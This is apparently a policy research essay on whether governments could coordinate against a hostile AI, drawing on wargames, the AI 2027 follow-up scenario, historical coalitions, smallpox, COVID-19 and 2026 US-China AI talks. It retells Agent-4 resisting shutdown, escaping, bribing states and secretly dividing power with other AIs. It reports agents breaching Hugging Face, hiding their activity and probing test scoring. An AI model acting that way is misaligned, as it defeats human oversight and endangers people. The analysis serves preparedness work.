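*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. In the game, teams act as governments and technology companies racing to build transformative AI. They usually formed national blocs, with American companies siding with the United States and Chinese companies with China. The losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. When teams agreed to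 slow down, they found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common. Still, good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate.

The facilitators came to believe that a successful agreement has to guarantee the survival of both democratic and non-democratic governments. This also matters when responding to a hostile AI, because a government that expected its rivals to use joint containment to overthrow it might prefer to risk facing the AI.

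The evidence for these patterns is weaker than one might expect from 43 games. It comes from interviews with the three lead facilitators about what they remembered, and people tend to remember dramatic games better than dull ones. One stated purpose of Intelligence Rising is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and its rules start the players in something like a race, so we would expect races to feature heavily in the results.

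### Exercises with several governments

In 2026, officials from several countries took part in exercises on AI and cyberattacks in which the opponents were human. The exercises closest to a loss-of-control crisis were three sessions for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In each country, fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model funded by the players' own government. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's maker no longer solved the problem.

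The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing and whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or also with potential adversaries. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. Acting against FlowGPT's developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. However, each session involved only one country, so nobody had to persuade a real foreign government.

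Teams from several countries worked together in an exercise at JATEC, a NATO centre for sharing Ukraine's wartime experience. FDD (2026), a think tank in Washington, reports that they coordinated less well than a real crisis would require, even though their governments were friendly and had agreed in advance to take part. Ministries didn't always align their messages, and teams struggled to synchronise their responses across time zones.

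In what appears to be the same exercise, Ukrainians played attackers from a fictional authoritarian state, according to the Czech site natoaktual.cz. They used AI-written messages to accuse the defending government of incompetence and corruption while offering help to people hit by the disaster. A hostile AI could do the same. If a government cut power to a city and the AI restored it, residents might put more pressure on the government than on the AI.

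Larger exercises show that multinational teams can work together. SecurityWeek reports that sixteen such teams, including a joint team from Latvia and Singapore, competed in 2026 at Locked Shields, a cyber-defence exercise that began in 2010 with four nations. However, the organisers had already decided who was on whose side, which players in the Robot Insurgency scenario found the hardest thing to decide.

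### Scenarios about deals between AIs and states

Written scenarios can cover the bargaining that most exercises leave out. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In one of its two endings, an American company discovers that its most capable model, Agent-4, is working against the company and shuts it down. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, now considers it a flaw that Agent-4 doesn't resist. The project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores what might happen if it did resist.

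In the new story, Agent-4 expects a shutdown and lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. It then allies with China's leading AI, which is also pursuing its own goals. After the United States orders its shutdown, Agent-4 publishes itself online so that any government with enough computers can run it, and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It claims the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. It offers the leaders technology and military help, and promises they can switch it off whenever they like.

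The United States responds with trade restrictions on governments that host Agent-4 and expels their diplomats. Governments that refuse it can share 15 per cent of American AI computing power and use a trusted American model if they let American inspectors check their large data centres. Close allies also get limited votes on major AI decisions. Many countries accept, but more than a dozen, including India, Brazil and Russia, begin using Agent-4.

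Their choice makes some sense given what they know. The United States is offering access that it could later withdraw, with no guarantee about future models, whereas they keep Agent-4's code once they download it. The human coalition is therefore asking for more trust than the AI, which delivers its side of the bargain up front. The American offer might have worked better if it had included computers on the recipients' own soil, although those computers could then have run Agent-4.

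Agent-4 also strengthens criminal and terrorist groups so that governments will be more willing to let it run their policing and cyberdefence. Tensions rise until Iran attacks an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Agent-4 and its Chinese partner estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, so they offer the leading American AI a deal. The AIs agree to leave Earth alone and divide the rest of the universe, with a quarter going to the United States and its allies. Publicly, governments sign an arms control treaty and shut down roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power for several months. A new AI, Consensus-1, then enforces both the treaty and the secret division. Most governments know only about the treaty. The authoritarian governments that trusted Agent-4 and its partner eventually fall.

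This ending depends on many assumptions. Experts have to remain unsure whether Agent-4 is hostile, even after a week of tests. Its many copies have to keep to a single plan. The American AI has to be trustworthy and to persuade the White House to negotiate. The AIs have to build Consensus-1 so that it keeps their bargain, and governments have to fail to notice what they have accepted. If there were five steps and each had an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, the whole sequence would have about a one in three chance.

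The scenario's author acknowledges that the final deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into world war. He chose to have it hold largely because that was easier to model. He also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and one in which it protected many nations' interests, but both ran into problems. The early part of the story needs far fewer assumptions. An AI only has to escape, run on computers that several governments control, and convince some leaders that a rival power is the greater danger. The scenario is most useful as a warning about leaders accepting an AI's offer because they fear a rival more.

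Kokotajlo finds the rapid crisis and grand treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, but says similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop games. This is weak corroboration because the games and the scenario come from the same organisation and probably reflect many of the same expectations.

### How far to trust the games

Four runs of Robot Insurgency are too few to establish how officials would usually behave. All four groups favoured cooperation with China against a rogue AI, but if only half of all possible groups would do so, all four would still do so one time in sixteen. The runs also weren't independent tests, because they used nearly the same script, with small changes between sessions, and RAND analysts identified the main themes from notes of the discussions.

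Every player in those runs was also on the American side. RAND has since widened the range of games, with one report (2026) on 26 loss-of-control games across five scenarios, including one on the Korean peninsula, and another (2026) on 17 games with European settings or locations. More games in more countries would help show whether American and European officials want different things, but separate games still wouldn't show what happens when governments make demands of each other.

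Players don't face the real consequences of their decisions, which could distort the results in either direction. A player who recommends working with China doesn't have to hand over network data, face an angry legislature or discover that China has refused. This probably makes cooperation look easier than it would be. But a player who orders a missile strike doesn't have to live with the deaths, which may help explain why games such as Intelligence Rising so often end in military action.

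Designers could fix some of these problems. Smith and colleagues plan to rerun their scenario with changes such as giving players the means to attribute the attack quickly. They could randomly assign groups to play with or without this ability to test whether faster attribution leads to more cooperation. Designers could also make the opponent less predictable. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame in which NATO defence attachés faced an AI that simulated a hostile state in the Arctic. A similar system could play a hostile AI and change its offers in response to the players.

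The most informative exercise would seat teams from rival countries in separate rooms, give them conflicting evidence about the attacker, and let the AI approach each team privately. None of the exercises described above did all of this. Organisers would have to decide how much to publish, because a detailed account of which governments gave in, and in return for what, would be useful to a real hostile AI.

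## Historical cases of states facing a common threat

States that face a common threat often unite, but usually late, after some of them have stood aside or made terms with the enemy. No state has ever faced a non-human opponent that could plan. The nearest cases are conquering states and diseases, because a hostile AI could bargain with its opponents and divide them, as a conquering state can, and could also spread through any country that failed to stop it, as a disease can.

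### Balancing and buck-passing

In political science, a state balances when it resists a threatening power, by arming itself or joining an alliance, and bandwagons when it sides with that power. In *The Origins of Alliances*, Walt (1987) drew on diplomatic history and a detailed study of Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979 to argue that balancing is far more common. Unlike earlier theorists, he argued that states unite against threats and not simply against power. A state looks threatening if it is strong, close by, well equipped to attack and apparently hostile. This helps explain why so many countries sided with the United States during the Cold War, even though the United States and its allies were stronger than the Soviet bloc.

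Walt also concluded that neither foreign aid nor political penetration, such as the use of agents and propaganda, is a powerful cause of alignment by itself. That is mildly encouraging if a hostile AI tries to buy governments, though the AI might have more to offer than Cold War loans and weapons. Alignment also depends on perceived intentions, which is less encouraging because an AI that attacked one country and helped its neighbours might look threatening only to its victim.

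Even a state that recognises a threat may prefer others to deal with it. Political scientists call this buck-passing, a form of free-riding. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, tried to explain why it was common before the Second World War but not before the First. When Germany occupied the Rhineland in 1936, France's foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead. Some British and French leaders hoped that Germany and the Soviet Union would hold each other in check or fight to exhaustion. Before 1914, the great powers had tied themselves so closely to their allies that one country's march to war pulled in the others, a pattern Christensen and Snyder call chain-ganging.

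Christensen and Snyder argue that allies' responses to a common threat depended on whether leaders believed attackers or defenders had the advantage. In 1914 leaders thought attackers did, so an ally left alone might collapse before help arrived. In the 1930s they thought defenders did, so an ally could probably hold out while others avoided the losses of war. Christensen and Snyder consider both beliefs mistaken. Two wars can't confirm a theory designed to explain them, but the mechanism is plausible. Governments that expected a hostile AI to spread slowly would be tempted to wait for others to act. If they expected it to win within days, they would join together at once, but one ally could then bomb a data centre and drag the rest into a fight they hadn't chosen.

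Randall Schweller identified two further reasons why states might not balance against a threat. In *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), he argued that states may join a rising power for gain, even if they don't fear it. In *Unanswered Threats* (2006), he attributed under-reaction to domestic politics. Leaders who disagree about a danger, or who govern a divided society, may be unable to impose the sacrifices needed to meet it. A government could therefore fail to act against a hostile AI even when it couldn't leave the task to another state.

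### Evidence from outside modern Europe

Most evidence for balancing comes from modern Europe, where no state permanently dominated the others. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) looked outside modern Europe. The companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), contains eight case studies, on Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek city-states and Persia, the rise of Rome, Rome's constitution and empire, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

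Kaufman and colleagues report that the outcome "over and over again" was hegemony, in which one state controlled the foreign policies of others. Under the standard theory, other states would unite against any state that threatened to dominate, and power would usually stay divided. The researchers examined what states tried to do as well as who won, because an alliance may form and still lose.

Historical cases suggest several obstacles to resisting a common threat. States left the effort to others, were unsure who the main threat was, or had powerful groups at home that resisted military and administrative reform. Ambitious rulers also offered some opponents rewards for staying out. In China, the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals between 230 and 221 BCE. Qi, the last of them, had stood aside while Qin destroyed the other five. According to the ancient historian Sima Qian, Qin had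 bribed Qi's chief minister.

The evidence from more recent European history is also mixed. In *Balancing in Neorealism* (2015), Parent and Rosato found that over the past two centuries great powers had typically avoided alliances but had consistently armed themselves and copied their rivals' military advances. Nexon's review of the literature, *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, concluded that at most a weak version of balance-of-power theory could survive. Walt still finds the theory useful, and in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (January 2026) he applied it to foreign reactions to Donald Trump's threats.

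If states behaved the same way towards a hostile AI, they would be more willing to strengthen their own networks than to join a shared response. They might also lack two advantages that helped earlier states. Europe's balance of power survived partly because states on its edges, notably Russia and the United States, entered its wars, but a hostile AI that operated worldwide would leave no outside state to intervene. Ancient empires also struggled to govern distant conquests because officials and messages travelled slowly, which would be less of a problem for an AI that could copy itself.

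### The coalitions against France

Between 1792 and 1815, France fought a series of coalitions whose members repeatedly made peace on their own. Prussia and Spain signed separate treaties at Basel in 1795, and Austria followed at Campo Formio in 1797. All three had promised Britain in 1793 not to stop fighting without its agreement.

Prussia made peace with France because it was short of money and wanted its army free for the partition of Poland. France offered to leave northern Germany in peace and secretly promised Prussia compensation for its lands west of the Rhine. Austria made peace after French troops advanced towards Vienna. It gave up Belgium and Lombardy and received Venice, which until that year had been an independent republic. In both cases, France offered land that belonged to somebody else. A hostile AI could likewise offer gains to one government at another's expense.

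British money did not keep Prussia in the war against revolutionary France. In 1794 Britain and the Dutch Republic agreed to pay for about 62,000 Prussian troops, but Britain stopped paying that autumn because the troops weren't fighting where it wanted them. Prussia made a separate peace with France in 1795 and stayed neutral for eleven years. When it fought France again in 1806, Napoleon had already defeated Austria, and Prussia lost about half its territory in the settlement that followed.

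By early 1814 the allies were winning but still feared another separate peace. Cannon writes in *Chaumont, treaty of* that Britain's foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, worried that Napoleon would reach one with an eastern power. Castlereagh negotiated the Treaty of Chaumont, dated 1 March 1814, between Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia. The table gives its main terms, from the text in Hansard's *HC Deb 02 May 1814 vol 27 cc622-31*, and the problem each could help solve.

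| Problem | Term of the treaty |
|---|---|
| Allies hold back their troops | Each power keeps 150,000 men in the field, not counting garrisons |
| One ally makes a separate deal | No power negotiates separately with France or signs a peace or truce without the others' consent |
| Some allies can't afford the war | Britain pays £5 million for 1814, in equal shares to Austria, Russia and Prussia |
| Allies take the money but don't fight | Britain pays monthly, and each power may post officers with the others' armies to report home |
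| France recovers and attacks again | For twenty years, each power sends 60,000 men to any ally that France attacks |

Under the *Treaty of Chaumont*, each of the three subsidised allies would receive about £1.67 million for the year, or about £11 for each of its 150,000 soldiers. Another article let Britain pay cash instead of sending its own men to an ally under attack, at £20 a year for each foot soldier and £30 for each cavalryman. By those rates, the subsidy covered about half the cost of an army or less, and the allies had to pay the rest. An additional article made Britain responsible for maintaining the Russian fleet in English ports, at an estimated cost of £500,000 for the year.

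The treaty combined several remedies from the theory of collective action, including fixed contributions, side payments and inspection. It set no penalty for making a separate peace. Britain could stop its monthly payments of £139,000, but that was little compared with the territory Napoleon might offer. The allies probably stayed together mainly because they expected to win soon. Paris fell on 31 March and Napoleon abdicated in April, so the ban on separate deals had to hold for only a few weeks.

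In January 1815, Britain and Austria were quarrelling with Russia and Prussia, their allies against Napoleon, over Poland and Saxony. They signed a secret alliance with France, which was by then under a restored king. Napoleon returned to power that March, found a copy in Paris and sent it to the Russian tsar, hoping to split the coalition. The tsar stayed in the coalition, and the four powers renewed their pledges of 150,000 men each. A hostile AI with access to government networks could also try to divide allies by leaking their secrets, and would have far more secrets to choose from.

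Napoleon also had help from within the states he fought. Dutch revolutionaries had welcomed French troops in 1795, and Bavaria's ruler sided with France, gaining land and a royal title, before changing sides in 1813. People who depended on a hostile AI for income, or believed in its cause, could help it in similar ways.

The coalitions had time that states facing an AI might lack. They learned from more than twenty years of defeats, and a state that had made a separate peace could usually rejoin the war later. A state that gave an AI control of its data centres might not get a second chance. Officers attached to an army could also see whether the promised soldiers were there. Inspectors could count closed data centres but might never know how many copies of the AI remained.

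### Smallpox eradication

Smallpox killed about three in ten of the people who caught it. Eradicating it required success in every country, because the disease could spread again from any country where it survived. Iran, for example, didn't report an outbreak that began in 1970. The disease reached Iraq, and in 1972 a traveller carried it to Yugoslavia, where it infected 175 people and killed 35. The Yugoslav authorities vaccinated about 18 million people to stop it.

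The Soviet Union proposed the worldwide eradication of smallpox to the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1958, at the height of the Cold War. It donated well over a billion doses of vaccine, while the United States financed a campaign in twenty countries of West and Central Africa. An American, Donald Henderson, led the WHO's intensified programme from 1967, which depended heavily on Soviet vaccine.

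Rich countries had a strong financial reason to help eradicate smallpox. The WHO estimates that the intensified eradication programme cost about $300 million from 1967 to 1979. Countries where smallpox was still spreading paid roughly $200 million of this, and international contributions came to about $98 million. The United States alone had been spending about $150 million a year on vaccination and quarantine to keep the disease out, so eight months of that spending would have covered all the international contributions. Even so, the WHO's member states approved the programme's first budget, $2.4 million a year, by only two votes.

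Eradicating smallpox was cheaper than protecting everybody from it. Health workers found they could stop outbreaks by isolating patients and vaccinating the people around them, so they had to reach every outbreak but didn't have to vaccinate everyone. In India, which had its worst epidemic in decades in 1974, they searched house to house and offered cash rewards for reports of cases. Sweden supplied much of the foreign money for India's final campaign. Some workers in South Asia vaccinated people by force.

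The last countries with smallpox needed more help than persuasion. Ethiopia's government gave priority to malaria and began its smallpox campaign only in 1971, with outside funds and foreign volunteers. Somali officials at first concealed an outbreak, but the government later declared an emergency and accepted international help. The last natural case occurred there in October 1977. Some states in a coalition against a hostile AI would likewise have more urgent problems, and others would be ashamed to report an intrusion.

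Eradicating smallpox was technically much easier than finding a hostile AI would be. Nearly everybody infected developed a visible rash, survivors were usually immune for life, and the virus had no animal hosts. It also couldn't study the campaign or bribe officials, as a hostile AI might. Even with a vaccine available from the start, the programme took more than a decade. Its success shows that rival states can cooperate on a task that any one of them could cause to fail, when partial progress is visible and the cost is low compared with the benefit. States disconnecting their networks to contain an AI might have neither advantage.

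Smallpox could also be used as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that his country had secretly continued to develop it as one. Eradication would have made such a weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating. The United States and Russia still hold stocks of the virus in high-security laboratories. States that defeated a hostile AI might likewise want to keep a copy for research or defence, and their rivals would have reason to suspect another motive.

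### State conduct during COVID-19

COVID-19 was much faster, and governments first protected their own supplies. In early March 2020, Germany banned most exports of masks and other protective equipment, and France took control of its stocks. Italy had asked other members of the European Union for equipment, but none immediately offered any. By late April, 80 countries and customs territories had banned or restricted exports of medical supplies or other pandemic-related goods, according to the World Trade Organization.

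Developing a vaccine went far better. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and companies had several effective vaccines by the end of the year. This was a best-shot task, and governments had strong reasons to pay for it. The United States alone committed more than $10 billion to developing and buying vaccines. But vaccines also have to be manufactured, and when one country bought doses, others had to wait longer for theirs.

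Governments had reserved 7.48 billion doses of Covid-19 vaccine by mid-November 2020, according to So and Woo. High-income countries, with 14 per cent of the world's people, had reserved 51 per cent of the doses. Most of the vaccines hadn't yet been approved, so ordering several was partly a sensible precaution. Governments still competed for doses after the vaccines arrived. In March 2021, Italy blocked a shipment of about 250,000 doses to Australia under new European export controls.

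COVAX, an international scheme to pool purchases of Covid-19 vaccines and supply countries that couldn't easily buy their own, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but didn't reach 1 billion until mid-January 2022. One reason was that it relied heavily on a single Indian manufacturer, and India suspended most vaccine exports in the spring of 2021 during its second wave. By the end of 2021, fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose. Almost any government would have found it hard to export vaccines while its own citizens were dying, so an emergency stockpile should not depend on one country's willingness to export.

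Chatham House cites official figures of more than 7 million deaths from COVID-19 and estimates of excess deaths between 19.2 million and 36.3 million. It attributes the weak international response partly to national interests, disputes over the origin of the virus and the politicisation of expertise. A hostile AI could deliberately create the same disputes. Unlike the virus, which adapted through mutation, it could follow the news and choose which governments to set against each other.

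During the pandemic, China and Russia also used exports of medical equipment and vaccines to win influence abroad. Such competition can help the recipients, but a state that owned the best defence against an AI might demand military or political concessions for it. Defensive software wouldn't run short the way vaccines did, but backup generators, replacement hardware and engineers could, and states might ban their export, as many did with medical supplies in 2020.

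### Whether crises leave lasting rules

An uncoordinated response might at least teach states to prepare for the next crisis. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House study, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) used desk research and interviews to compare COVID-19, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the WannaCry cyberattack. They chose cases that differed in global impact, in how far countries' outcomes depended on one another, and in the kind of response. They argue that lasting reform works best where states already have institutions, expertise and monitoring systems to build on.

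The main example of successful coordination is the response to the 2008 financial crisis. Central banks and finance ministries coordinated emergency loans and guarantees, and governments later strengthened banking rules and turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board. Chatham House gives four reasons for this success: all major economies suffered, officials understood how the crisis spread, institutions already existed, and a few of those institutions had the authority to act quickly. However, countries that had little say in the new rules still had to accept them. In an AI crisis, governments in that position might find a separate offer from the AI more attractive.

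WannaCry looks more like an AI incident. In May 2017 this malicious program infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, and Chatham House puts the worldwide damage at about $8 billion. An independent researcher stopped its spread by registering a web address that the program checked before running. A hostile AI would be unlikely to leave such a simple off-switch. Investigators later traced the attack to a group linked to North Korea. It exploited a software flaw that the US National Security Agency had kept secret for its own use before hackers stole the agency's tool for exploiting it.

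Chatham House counts the response as a success within Britain, where it strengthened central coordination, but finds that it produced few international rules because no international body had jurisdiction. The study therefore has one clear international success and two disappointments. It can't show which of the four conditions mattered, because the financial crisis had all four. It also risks judging institutions by their results. The WHO existed before COVID-19, had emergency procedures and declared an emergency in January 2020, yet the study treats it as too weak to count as a foundation. That may well be right, but an institution's strength has to be judged before a crisis if it is to be used to predict the outcome.

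Adding other crises makes the pattern less clear.

| Crisis | Relevant international institution beforehand | Lasting international rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wars with Napoleon | None | Regular meetings of the great powers |
| Sinking of the *Titanic*, 1912 | No permanent body for ship safety | A safety convention in 1914, whose successors remain in force |
| German occupation of the Rhineland, 1936 | League of Nations | None |
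| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Several, including the G20 | Stronger banking rules and the Financial Stability Board |
| WannaCry, 2017 | None with jurisdiction | Few |
| COVID-19 | WHO | A Pandemic Agreement with weak commitments on vaccine access and funding |

Two of the three crises without a relevant institution led to substantial rules, compared with one of the three with an institution. Like Chatham House's three cases, these six aren't a random sample, so they don't show that institutions are useless. They do suggest that states can create new arrangements after a sufficiently alarming event, and that an existing institution won't help much if its strongest members refuse to use it. The WHO's history supports the second point. It coordinated the eradication of smallpox with American and Soviet support, but couldn't stop its members from competing for masks and vaccines.

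Existing institutions may matter more during a crisis than after one. The powers that defeated Napoleon had months to negotiate at Vienna, and governments had almost two years to draft rules after the *Titanic* sank. States facing a hostile AI might have only days, so they would have to use whatever contacts and procedures they already had.

Unlike a bank failure or a virus, the AI could also deliberately undermine the other conditions on Chatham House's list. It could spare some major powers so that they didn't all suffer equally, plant false evidence about what had caused the damage, and impersonate the officials with authority to respond. States could make this harder by agreeing beforehand who would examine the evidence and by keeping ways to contact one another that didn't depend on the networks under attack.

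## How governments have handled AI incidents and warning channels since 2024

In 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems in the United States and Australia, which gave governments some experience of AI acting outside its instructions. None of these cases was a campaign against humanity, and companies could stop the agents without help from foreign states. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how governments would fight a hostile AI, but better evidence of how long a warning can take to reach the people affected. The United States and China also agreed that year to create an incident channel, but they have published very little about how it will work.

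### Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents were involved and that they tried to conceal their activity. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the agents' test was scored.

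OpenAI needed a week after the attack ended to trace it to agents under its own control. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise also waited a week to learn that AI agents were behind the attack they faced, a delay that now looks like a reasonable guess. Investigators would probably need longer to identify an AI running on stolen computers, because no developer could check its records.

Australia waited much longer for a warning. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until 10 September, 84 days later. By then Hugging Face, another victim, had announced its own break-in, and OpenAI had traced it. Outside investigators had published their reports two weeks before Australia was told.

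Anthropic, like OpenAI, has had such incidents. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public learned of the earliest breach about three months or more after it happened.

Companies handled most of the response. OpenAI contained its agents and later paused part of its training for two weeks, while METR and Redwood Research examined the break-in at Hugging Face. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in, Axios reported. No joint government response to either incident is publicly known.

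The delay in telling Australia is more worrying than the lack of a joint response. If the agent had entered a Chinese government portal instead, a direct line between Washington and Beijing would have been useless until Washington knew about the intrusion, which depended on OpenAI. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents.

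### Grok's sexualised images

Governments have also responded unevenly to an AI harm that most of them condemned. From late December 2025, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of real women and of children, and posted them on Musk's social network X. India gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing about the images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one two weeks later. California's attorney general also opened one. In January, the US Defense Department announced that it would bring Grok onto its networks.

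Governments acted separately, under different laws and on different timetables, although this should have been an easy case for joint action. Everybody knew which company was responsible, the images were public, and fixing the problem would have required almost nothing from other countries.

Governments acting separately still had some effect. X first limited image generation to paying users, then announced tighter restrictions on editing pictures of real people. In the terms of collective action theory, the pressure was roughly additive, since each threat of a ban or fine increased it. Some of the unevenness in governments' responses may also reflect differences between legal systems rather than a wish to leave the work to others. But governments could threaten X because it had revenue and a legal presence in their countries, and a hostile AI might have neither.

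### From Geneva to Claude Mythos

The United States and China first discussed AI dangers at a high level in November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California. They authorised officials to meet in Geneva the following year. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that it went badly. The Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls, which Beijing saw as an attempt to hold China back.

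People who know the talks disagree about what the Chinese delegates believed. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that China was more interested in using AI across its economy, so American talk of losing control of it seemed abstract. He also thought Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Daniel Remler, who took part in the talks for the US State Department, doubts that China is as uninterested in AGI or as unaware of its risks as it claims. Better evidence of the danger could have brought the two sides closer if Sullivan is right. But the Chinese delegates may have already understood the danger and preferred to bargain over chips, which would fit Remler's view.

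Biden and Xi reached a narrow understanding in Peru in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is easier to accept than most limits on AI, because neither leader would gain much by handing that decision to a machine. The understanding included no inspections, and relations were tense. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that Biden also raised deep concerns about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure. Sullivan still considered the understanding a breakthrough and urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but he found them uninterested.

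Their view changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Remler said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by the model "to the point of despair".

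One powerful model seems to have done more to restart talks than years of warnings about runaway AI, but it may have alarmed the two governments for different reasons. Washington may have worried that someone would steal or copy it, and the White House had accused Chinese actors in April of copying American systems on an industrial scale. Beijing may have worried that the United States would use it against China. Governments with these fears would both want a hotline, even if neither was thinking about an AI that had escaped human control.

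### The September agreement

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the proposal left out chip export controls, which had dominated the talks in Geneva. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

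Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and both governments published the results. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American version from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* gives the Chinese foreign ministry's wording.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
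| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose of the talks | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Warning line | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |

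The two texts match closely except for the name of the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Beijing kept writing "AI" and, according to Reuters, said it valued Washington's use of the new term, which falls short of adopting it. The difference is probably harmless, since American officials use the two terms for the same thing. But a literal reading of "SI incident" would exclude the OpenAI agents' break-ins, because those agents were not superintelligent.

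The US and Chinese governments disagree more about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Two days after the White House published its account, the Chinese foreign ministry called the dialogue an important pathway for AI that benefits everyone and repeated that the United Nations should have a central role in governing it, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports the same position in *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

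The leaders also differed in tone. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. At the White House, Xi then called for AI to remain "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi's statement does not show that China had changed its mind since Geneva, because Beijing had used nearly the same phrase in its AI governance proposals of 2023. Bessent's list of possible topics, which included uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside government control, is a better sign of change.

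Neither announcement set out a procedure, and the American fact sheet doesn't define "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

### What November added

Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, a week before travelling to China. He expected the two governments to exchange best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The dialogue was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He confirmed separately that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. He warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

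Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent through data centres abroad. China threatened countermeasures. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and that the Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI. The United States had not yet published its own account.

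Bessent announced the main result on television the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously and that humans should always be involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also said competition over AI would not affect this agreement. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" the same day, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

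This goes further than the nuclear understanding of 2024 because it covers military decisions in general, but it is also much vaguer. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks contains it. The two governments would still have to decide which operations count as major and how much a human must do, since someone who approves hundreds of an AI's recommendations an hour may control very few of the decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that they have not explained how anyone would check compliance.

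The Shenzhen meeting was separate from the AI dialogue promised for November. The Taiwanese news group UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed the next round for 27 November. Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng had led the first round. It is unclear from public reports whether the second took place.

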